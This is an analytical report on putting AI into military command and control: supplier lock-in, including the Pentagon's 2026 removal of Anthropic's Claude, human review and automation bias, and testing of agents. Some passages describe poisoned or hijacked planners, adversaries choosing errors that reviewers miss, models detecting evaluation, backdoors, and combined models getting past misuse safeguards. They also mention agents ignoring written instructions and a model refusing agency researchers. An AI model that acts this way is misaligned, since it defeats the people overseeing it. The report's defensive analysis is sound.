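Under zero trust, a program checks every request for access, even one from inside the network. It checks who or what is making the request, from which device, and whether that user may see that item, then logs the decision. At the river, these checks would keep the planner agent out of the neighbouring division's drone schedule, however it justified the request.

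According to the U.S. Army's 2025 memo on the early NGC2 prototype, the Army could not control access, see what users were doing, or verify the software itself. Zero trust's checks and logs would address the first two problems but do much less about the third. A gatekeeper program can confirm that software is what the supplier delivered, but finding out whether the supplier wrote it safely requires people who can inspect the code.

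The Army replied that it had quickly dealt with the flaws, but it was reporting on its own repairs. In a fair test, outside specialists would repeat the original review on the version that divisions receive.

Zero trust also makes it easier to add partners. Lucas and colleagues want C2 to take in new partners quickly while sharing only selected information with each, which is hard if anyone who joins the network can read everything on it.

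The main drawback is that if every request needs approval from a central service, a battalion that loses its link to that service, for example through jamming, is locked out of its own reports. The usual solution is to issue passes that work offline for a limited time. A 24-hour pass gets a battalion through a day of jamming, but an enemy who captures its computer may be able to read its reports for a day. A one-hour pass limits that exposure to an hour, but locks the battalion out if the jamming lasts longer. For a unit that expects to be cut off, the sensible compromise is a long-lasting pass that gives access to very little.

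### Replacing a supplier

Modularity means that staff can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. This mainly requires a fixed format for what passes between components. For example, every sorter might have to supply a report number, an urgency from 1 to 5 and a link to the original. The combiner can then work with any firm's sorter. Some detail is lost, because the format has no field for a sorter's explanation of why a rating is uncertain. The same rating can also mean different things from different sorters. If the old sorter gave a 4 to one report in ten and the new one gives it to one in three, officers used to the old sorter will misread the new ratings from the start.

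The Pentagon found out in 2026 how hard it is to replace an AI component without this preparation. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems in March 2026.

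The dispute began in late 2025, when the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

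Pentagon officials argued that both categories have many grey areas, and that the military cannot settle individual cases with a private company. They said that once the military has bought a tool, its own standards and procedures determine how to use it (Axios, *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). Both sides had a point, since a supplier knows where its model fails, but a commander can't consult the company during a battle.

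On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. In a memo of 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Companies had the same deadline to stop using the products on Pentagon contracts. Davies could exempt critical work that had no viable alternative.

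Even identifying everything that had to be removed was difficult. In Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026), a Reuters report, the contracts lawyer Franklin Turner says that most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain, since their software might include open-source code that came from the company. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* also reports that the Justice Department told a court that one of the two designations would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, so a system could be officially free of Claude and still run on code that Claude wrote.

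### How long the removal took

In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran campaign (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved, including all the Maven work, which had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

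The BBC's sources disagree with Michael about Maven. In MyJoyOnline's copy of the story, several people familiar with the matter say Claude was embedded in Maven and was still in use the week before. Michael spoke on the record but had good reason to describe a smooth transition, while most of the BBC's sources are unnamed. Both accounts may be partly right if the main Maven tasks had moved off Claude but some users had not.

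By either account, full removal took about seven months, a month more than Hegseth had allowed, even with a presidential order behind it. Lauren Kahn of CSET told the BBC that the delay shows such tools are "not just plug and play". The department could presumably have switched Claude off in a day and worked without it. It needed the seven months to replace Claude without losing what it did. A military that discovered a backdoor could not wait that long.

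Michael himself calls relying on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its competitors. The department now uses several. He says Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and find xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he gives no figures for accuracy. The new arrangement is more diverse than the old one, but less than the number of models suggests, because those that run inside Maven still depend on Palantir's platform.

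The designation also acted as a common-cause failure. It simultaneously affected every component that contained Claude, although none of them had a technical fault. A supplier's bankruptcy or a contract dispute could do the same.

### What the courts have ruled

Anthropic challenged designations made under two laws and has so far won one case and lost the other. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act by two votes to one.

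The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court didn't dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. But it read the second law as not requiring a bad motive. The majority wrote that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought both laws require it.

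The courts' assessments of the technical risk are the most useful part for anyone designing a decision chain. The government first claimed that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic also cannot see how the department uses Claude, so its two restrictions exist only in the contract.

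The appeals court looked at design instead. Anthropic acknowledges building some restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that it might build in more. One piece of evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The California court noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, so the incident is weak evidence about military systems. The broader worry is still sound, because any supplier, even one with no access to the model now in use, can change the next one.

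The second designation remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating it as binding. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

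### Decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu's *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the dispute to argue that a state should be able to buy models without letting suppliers set the limits of military decisions. It defines decision sovereignty as control over six things.

| Control over | What it means | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | A summary can't support moving the reserve unless the original reports come with it |
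| Routing | Which component does each task, and what takes over | The fixed rules take over when the sorter stops |
| Version | When to update, and when to go back | No updates during a battle |
| Constraints | What a component may refuse, and when a case goes to a more senior person | Anything near the neutral border goes to the commander |
| Audit | Logs and the origin of each output | The staff keep the logs, not the supplier |
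| Action | Final approval | A named officer signs each order |

They list five ways in which a supplier can gain influence without meaning any harm: building in its own policies, changing the model through updates, being able to withdraw it, keeping its workings hidden, and letting customers get used to it. The fifth is easy to overlook. One US official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly so that they learn to use AI. They probably do learn, but after a year some of them may never have done the job without it.

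Wei and Shu propose a state-owned software layer between the models and the people who act. It selects the model, applies the rules, keeps the logs and can swap one supplier for another. Their test for buyers is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The Pentagon's classified systems would probably have failed this test in early 2026.

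Wei and Shu offer only arguments for their proposal and report no experiments. They present the design as the public version of their own framework, the Energetic Paradigm. They keep that framework's inner workings secret, so nobody can check whether those workings add anything. The public part is mostly sensible engineering, and a headquarters can adopt it without the rest.

Control over constraints is the hardest of the six to get. An outer layer can block a request that the model would have answered, but it can't force an answer from a model whose supplier trained it to refuse. The state would have to train its own model or keep another supplier's ready. A department that sets the constraints is also responsible for any mistakes in them. If it discards a supplier's warning that a model is unreliable at some task, it needs to replace that warning with its own test results.

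The state-owned layer is meant to prevent a single point of failure, but it can become one itself because every model's output passes through it. It should be small enough for a few people to understand and have a spare that runs on separate equipment. Staff also need a way to bypass it, even if that means carrying a printed report across the room.

### No action on a model's output alone

Wei and Shu's last safeguard prevents any model's output from directly triggering an action that is violent, coercive or strategically important. Models produce recommendations in a fixed format, and only an authorised person can turn one into an order. The system that sends orders should enforce this by accepting them only from an officer's account that the model cannot use, because agents sometimes ignore written instructions. A planning model that has been poisoned, or that follows an instruction hidden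 in an enemy document, then cannot carry out the terrible plan it may produce.

Following the rule takes time, and applying it to every action would exclude the agent that moves the headquarters' own drones. A looser version works for small, reversible actions like these drone movements. The agent submits a request, and a simple program approves it only if it falls within limits that an officer set beforehand, such as the permitted area and the fuel each drone must keep in reserve.

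The rule has no effect on mistakes of omission, such as when the sorter filed the patrol's report about farm lorries, because these mistakes trigger no action that the rule could block.

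## Making human review catch the AI's errors

Several safeguards in the decision chain end with an officer who signs an order or rejects a proposal. They work only if that officer notices when the proposal is wrong. In experiments, people who check machine output often miss its mistakes, and many feel confident even when they miss them.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch the AI's errors, a reviewer needs all four of the following: time, information that did not come from the AI, the competence to judge the proposal, and the authority to refuse it without penalty. Suppose an AI planner proposes sending the reserve north. An experienced officer with half an hour and full authority will still approve the proposal if the only evidence available is an AI summary that left out a patrol's report. An officer who has spoken to the patrol may also approve it if 19 other proposals are waiting.

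Time pressure may make mistakes larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. Under time pressure, that rate was unchanged, but the experts' final estimates were further from the truth. The usable sample was small, so these findings are tentative.

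There is better evidence that reviewers need independent information. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The final diagnosis repeated the AI's mistake in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the diagnosis without AI had also been wrong, and only 12 changed from right to wrong. Greater scepticism about the AI could have prevented those 12 errors. In the other 81 cases, the pathologists probably needed evidence beyond what they and the model had both misread.

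Competence means skill at the task, not experience with AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people checked the work of a coding agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of those mistakes and beginners fixed 17%. People who often used such agents did no better than people who rarely did. The reviewer of a movement plan at the river should therefore be someone who has planned movements, and that skill may erode after months of leaving the planning to the AI.

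Fewer tests have examined how authority affects review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that reviewers should not benefit from approval. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped to generate the target. That gives the person a reason to check carefully, but it could backfire if commanders investigate only delays, because approving would then be safer for the reviewer's career. The headquarters should record good refusals as carefully as bad approvals.

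### One wrong proposal an hour

Suppose the AI makes 20 proposals an hour and one of them is wrong, which adds up to 24 errors a day. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors misses nearly ten a day, and one who catches 20% misses about 19. Reviewing every proposal leaves three minutes for each.

If an enemy has compromised the component, these figures are too optimistic. A 60% catch rate is an average over easy and hard errors. Half of the errors might be obvious, such as a route over a bridge that no longer exists, and the reviewer catches all of them. The other half look right, and the reviewer catches only 20%. An enemy who can choose the errors will choose only the second kind, so the catch rate falls to 20% even if the reviewer works just as hard and the number of errors stays the same.

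The enemy can also choose when the errors occur and what they affect. Suppose the component makes five plausible errors on the night of the crossing, any one of which would leave the crossing undefended if missed. With a 20% chance of catching each error, the reviewer has only about a 0.03% chance of catching all five (0.2⁵), but a 67% chance of catching at least one. The staff should therefore treat a single suspicious error as a reason to recheck everything the component produced that night.

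### How readily people follow wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to act on a machine's wrong advice and to overlook problems it didn't flag. Most of the experiments below measure only the first kind of error, because it is easier to set up.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds, each limited to seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, the respondent answered, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change the answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

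The chance that people switched their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. If they are right, a short introductory course could make officers trust the AI more. People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

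The results are weaker evidence of error than the paper's title suggests, because they include every switch, even those to the right answer. Respondents also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough to check the AI's advice. After adjustment for practice scores and other differences, the cadets had an 8.3% predicted chance of following wrong advice, compared with 18.2% for the other group.

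That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The public had taken the survey three years earlier, before chatbots became common, and the cadets were volunteers. They also compared each aircraft with a guide that showed the right answer, but an officer judging whether a column is about to cross a river has no such guide.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public. This figure probably exaggerates the cadets' distrust. The paper describes the count as covering only trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. But the count covers 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 easy rounds in which cadets would be expected to receive any AI advice (236 cadets with five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice per round). It therefore seems to include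 trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would be counted as rejecting good advice.

Experienced professionals in other settings have done much worse than the cadets. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The cadets likely did better because they had to give their own answer before seeing the advice.

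The size of automation bias varies a lot across studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. It was weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A headquarters should therefore measure the bias in its own reviewers rather than assume the rate found in radiology.

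The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is a closer match for agents that hand over finished work. Each participant received some correct code, some code that visibly failed a check, and some that passed the check but broke a requirement. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions, but participants fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A commander therefore can't find out whether a review worked by asking the reviewer how sure they are.

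Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect after finding it, so five more minutes on the other tasks would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

### When a person and an AI do worse together

A reviewer can also make results worse by overruling an AI that was right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

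| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.64 means the average person with AI help did better than about 74% of people without it. AI usually helped people, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. For choices between fixed options, such as whether to approve a proposal, the average effect of working together was −0.27 compared with the better of the two alone.

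Two tasks from one of the experiments suggest why. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, although the averages can't prove it.

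A later study by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI, which produces text or images. Its 420 papers hardly overlap with the earlier set, but they show the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the study's 1,955 results. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the results give no reason to think that newer AI has solved the problem.

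A headquarters keeps a human reviewer partly for the day when an AI component has degraded or an enemy has altered it. Removing the reviewer because the AI outperforms the staff would make sense if the AI always performed as it did in testing, but average results from working systems don't measure how useful the reviewer is when it doesn't. Those results do show a drawback of review, which is that reviewers will sometimes reject good proposals.

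Human review should have fewer drawbacks if reviewers concentrate on what they know and the AI doesn't. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this finding was exploratory. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) applies the same idea to buying software. A bomb detector that finds a few devices that soldiers would miss may help a team more than one that finds many they would have seen anyway. At the river, an officer with three minutes will probably add more by calling the patrol than by rereading the planner's reasoning.

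### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near Iraq's border with Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery.

In 2004 the Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry, which found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The operators had about a minute to decide. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The operators had almost no information apart from what the Patriot system gave them. The battery's communications equipment had not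 arrived, so they reached their headquarters by radio through another battery and lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

Neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would have replied, but the missing reply must have looked to the crew like confirmation of a missile. A call to somebody who knew the Tornado's return route could have shown which it was. The inquiry also thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, if the crew had waited. But waiting would have seemed very dangerous to people who believed a missile was coming for them.

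On 2 April, another Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's history *Army of None* (2018), the battery's screens showed a false ballistic-missile track. Crews had been keeping their launchers on standby since the first accident, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. In that account, nobody meant the order as permission to shoot, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired without further human action.

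Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings. This explains the accidents better than operator carelessness does. A US Defense Science Board task force similarly found in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. A person had formal control in both accidents, but the first crew had no independent information and the second didn't know that its order would fire the missiles.

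### Petrov's false alarm

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a missile-warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false, according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with Petrov. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

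Unlike the Patriot operators, Petrov had information besides the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He knew that the military had rushed the warning system into service and that it had faults. The specialists watching the satellite's visual feed couldn't see a missile. Ground radars would provide a separate check, but only minutes later, after he had made his report.

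His job also made it easier to doubt the warning. He had minutes instead of one minute, and he was reporting to people who would decide what to do, not firing a weapon to save his own life. Still, he later put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50-50. The military reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly during the alarm, which is unlikely to have encouraged other officers to question a warning.

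Petrov's decision is a single success, so it doesn't prove that a person in the chain will catch the machine's mistakes, though people often cite it as proof. We don't know how many other duty officers would have reported an attack. His best reason for doubting the alarm also depended on luck, because the fault happened to produce only five false launches. Five hundred would have matched what he expected of a real attack, and an enemy who deliberately corrupts a warning system would try to match what its operators expect.

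### Comparing the remedies

The time costs below are estimates for the river headquarters, with 20 proposals an hour and a basic review of three minutes each.

| Remedy | Evidence | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations from the AI | Mixed; they help most when the reviewer can check them quickly | 10 minutes an hour, at 30 seconds each |
| Showing the AI's uncertainty | No clear benefit on average | A few seconds each |
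| A human judgement before seeing the AI's | Reduces over-reliance but doesn't remove it | 100 minutes an hour, at five minutes each |
| Planted test errors | Good for measuring reviewers; little direct evidence that they improve them | Three minutes per planted error, plus the time to write it |
| A second reviewer | Depends on having different information | 60 minutes an hour |

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but their results are among the most disappointing. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference. The 2026 one linked them to larger gains over people working alone, but the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm.

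Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Ryseff, a policy analyst at RAND, therefore slightly overstates the limits of explanations in arguing that they show how the AI reached its answer, not how to reach the right one. A reviewer who can't work out the answer does mostly learn that the AI has been thorough. An explanation such as "The enemy is massing in the north because of recent activity" is little use to a busy officer. Links to the three reports behind it are more useful, because the officer can see in a minute that two of them repeat the first.

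A better display can also make reviewers faster and more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

Displaying the AI's confidence takes almost no time, but the 2024 meta-analysis found that it had no significant effect. The West Point cadets did respond to a related cue, switching answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the label in the experiment was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding only to a claim about quality, which a compromised component can also display. Uncertainty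 ratings are worth showing only if somebody outside the component checks them against results.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer has more support, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It also leaves a record of the reviewer's initial judgment, which the staff can compare with the final decision. It doesn't always work, since Horowitz and Kahn's respondents all answered first and many still switched. It also wouldn't have helped with the 81 pathology readings in which the person had already made a mistake. If each review took five minutes, reviewing every proposal this way would take more than an hour and a half of work per hour, so the headquarters should keep it for decisions such as committing the reserve.

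Planted errors are false proposals that a supervisor adds to the AI's proposals to see whether the reviewer catches them. Out of 20, a reviewer who catches 60% should find about 12, and one who catches 20% about four. At one planted error an hour, the difference would show within a day. The supervisor must be able to withdraw each planted error before anybody acts on it, and should make some of them plausible, because a reviewer who catches only obvious errors would otherwise look better than they are.

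Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert, but this is less certain. In the coding experiment, people caught half of the hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the drop may partly be chance. If the drop is real, occasional tests won't keep reviewers alert for long, and planted errors need to come often and unpredictably.

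A second reviewer catches fewer of the first reviewer's missed errors than independence would predict, because reviewers who see the same material find the same errors difficult. If each reviewer missed 40% of errors independently, both would miss only 16%, and 0.16 errors an hour would get through instead of 0.4. In the earlier example, however, each reviewer catches every obvious error but only 20% of the plausible ones, which are half the total. Both reviewers then miss 64% of the plausible errors, so 0.32 errors an hour get through, only a fifth fewer than with one reviewer.

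If the second reviewer can call the patrols and therefore catches 60% of the plausible errors, the figure falls to 0.16. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict before reaching their own, or the two may agree only because the first influenced the second. A headquarters should fund a second source of information before a second reviewer.

### The cost in speed

The obvious objection to careful review is that it slows down systems that armed forces adopt for their speed. A 2024 UK government note explains that operational data arrives faster than people can absorb it, so commanders need machines to help. But the note also says that the human overseer needs to understand how the machine reached its decision, which takes time.

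Review often takes only part of the time the AI saves. The software in the DASH trials saved about 18 minutes on courses of action, so staff who spent ten minutes on review would still finish about eight minutes sooner. The saving is less certain elsewhere. *AI Consilium* cites a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

The staff can also spend more time on serious proposals than on small ones. Suppose five of the 20 proposals an hour have serious consequences and 15 are small and reversible. The reviewer could spend nine minutes on each serious proposal and one minute on each small one, instead of three minutes on each, and still finish in an hour. If this raises the catch rate for serious proposals from 60% to 80% and lowers it for small ones to 20%, the results would be as follows.

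| Errors let through per hour | Three minutes each | Nine minutes or one |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Small | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The total rises, but serious errors halve, which is worthwhile if the staff can reverse the small ones. The catch rates are invented, so the headquarters would have to measure its own. It should also sort proposals by the type of action, such as moving the reserve or firing near the border, rather than by the AI's rating of their importance, because a compromised planner could mark a dangerous proposal as routine.

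Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. This is worth the delay for targets because nobody can reverse a strike, but requiring such careful review for everything would probably make review worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the users had let the agent act without asking. They accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of approval requests in a session.

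When an operator approves an action within two seconds, as with an incoming missile, the approval shouldn't count as a check. Such decisions depend on the limits that officers set beforehand and on everyone knowing which order will make the system fire, which the second Patriot crew did not know.

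## Testing and monitoring AI components, and deciding when to withdraw one

A reviewer who judges proposals one at a time cannot easily notice that the AI component producing them has been getting worse over several months. Other people therefore have to test each component before it enters the decision chain, monitor it afterwards, and decide when to withdraw it, meaning to deliberately remove it from the chain.

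### What tests can establish before deployment

A test can put an upper limit on how often a component fails. If the river headquarters' sorter handles 300 urgent test reports and misses none, its true miss rate is probably below 1%, because a sorter that missed 1% would handle all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 urgent reports with no misses, and few headquarters will have that many reports.

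The limit applies only to reports like those in the test. An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the sorter gets 98% of 2,000 test reports right. It might be right on 99% of the 1,960 ordinary reports but only half of the 40 that mention boats. Larwood and colleagues therefore advise testers to measure accuracy separately for each type of input, and to compare the test data with the data they expect in operation.

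Nobody can test software on every possible report, so testers usually group inputs that the software should treat alike and try a few from each group. This works fairly well for a sorter that handles each report separately and stores nothing from earlier ones.

A clean test result can be misleading. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in service. Tests also miss a backdoor unless they include its trigger. Rao and colleagues also cite an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A buyer worried about tampering should therefore ask the supplier for training data as well as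 the finished model.

### Why agents are harder to test

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that AI agents undermine the reasoning behind conventional tests. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and looked for the assumptions behind each practice. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. The eight assumptions they found fall into four groups.

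| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How an agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe the inputs, tools and possible actions in advance | It chooses its own sources and tools, and combines them in new ways |
| Stability | Results repeat, and stay valid until somebody changes the system | Each step builds on the last, and its memory and priorities change in use |
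| Composability | Parts that work separately will work together | Agents pass each other free text, which the next agent may interpret differently |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | It is opaque, keeps changing, and may act faster than anyone can follow |

Richard and colleagues illustrate the problem of specifiability with software that reassigns units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas, which is harmless. Another is dangerous because it moves the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign a single unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and test only the harmless one.

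One example of a stability problem is an agent that keeps a shared map up to date and passes its own inferences to the next watch along with the actual observations, without marking which are which. The agent's behaviour changes as these inferences build up, but its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest.

There is some experimental evidence on composability. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which each of two models gave unsafe output in less than 3% of attempts to misuse it alone, but an attacker who combined the two succeeded 43% of the time. The attacker combined the models deliberately, so the figure doesn't predict how a headquarters' own agents would behave, but it shows that testing each part separately isn't enough.

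Test results show that the planner is fit for use only if there is reason to think it will behave in the field as it did in the test. That reason is weaker when the planner is an agent, so a programme can complete every required test without knowing how its agent will behave next month.

Richard and colleagues' argument is persuasive for agents that keep a memory and choose their own tools, although they inferred the problems from how agents and tests work and ran no tests themselves. They read only public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. The argument applies much less to the sorter, and their study excludes simple machine-learning software of that kind.

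A headquarters can also avoid some of the difficulty by clearing the planner's memory every night and allowing it only a fixed list of tools and sources. A test on Monday would then still be informative on Friday. Richard and colleagues point out that freezing an agent's memory may remove the ability that made it useful. For the river planner the loss seems bearable, because the staff can keep the planning history themselves and give the planner a checked copy each morning.

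### What could replace the old tests

Richard and colleagues recommend replacing a broad claim, such as "the planner is safe", with narrow claims that evidence can support. The evidence would have an expiry date, and a named person would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. The decision to field a system would stay open while the system was in service. They also survey many methods, of widely varying maturity, that could supply the evidence.

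| Proposal | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded mission | Define the tasks and conditions in which the agent may work, and test across that range | Self-driving car developers use it; war is harder because an enemy changes the conditions |
| Checking the route as well as the result | Inspect every source, tool and step the agent used | Benchmarks exist, but automated judges are unreliable |
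| Enforced limits | A separate program blocks forbidden actions before they happen | Usable now for simple rules, but not for vague aims |
| Repeated runs | Run the same case many times to measure normal variation | Usable now, at the cost of computing time |
| Behaviour monitoring | Compare the agent's recent actions with its normal range | Prototypes, with little evidence from real use |
| Recording and replay | Record what the agent received and did, then run it again | Tools exist, but few systems in use record enough |
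| Correcting memory | Remove a false belief and everything that depends on it | Research stage |
| Testing the whole group of agents | Insert known faults and see how far they spread | Engineers have long done this with other systems; immature for agents |

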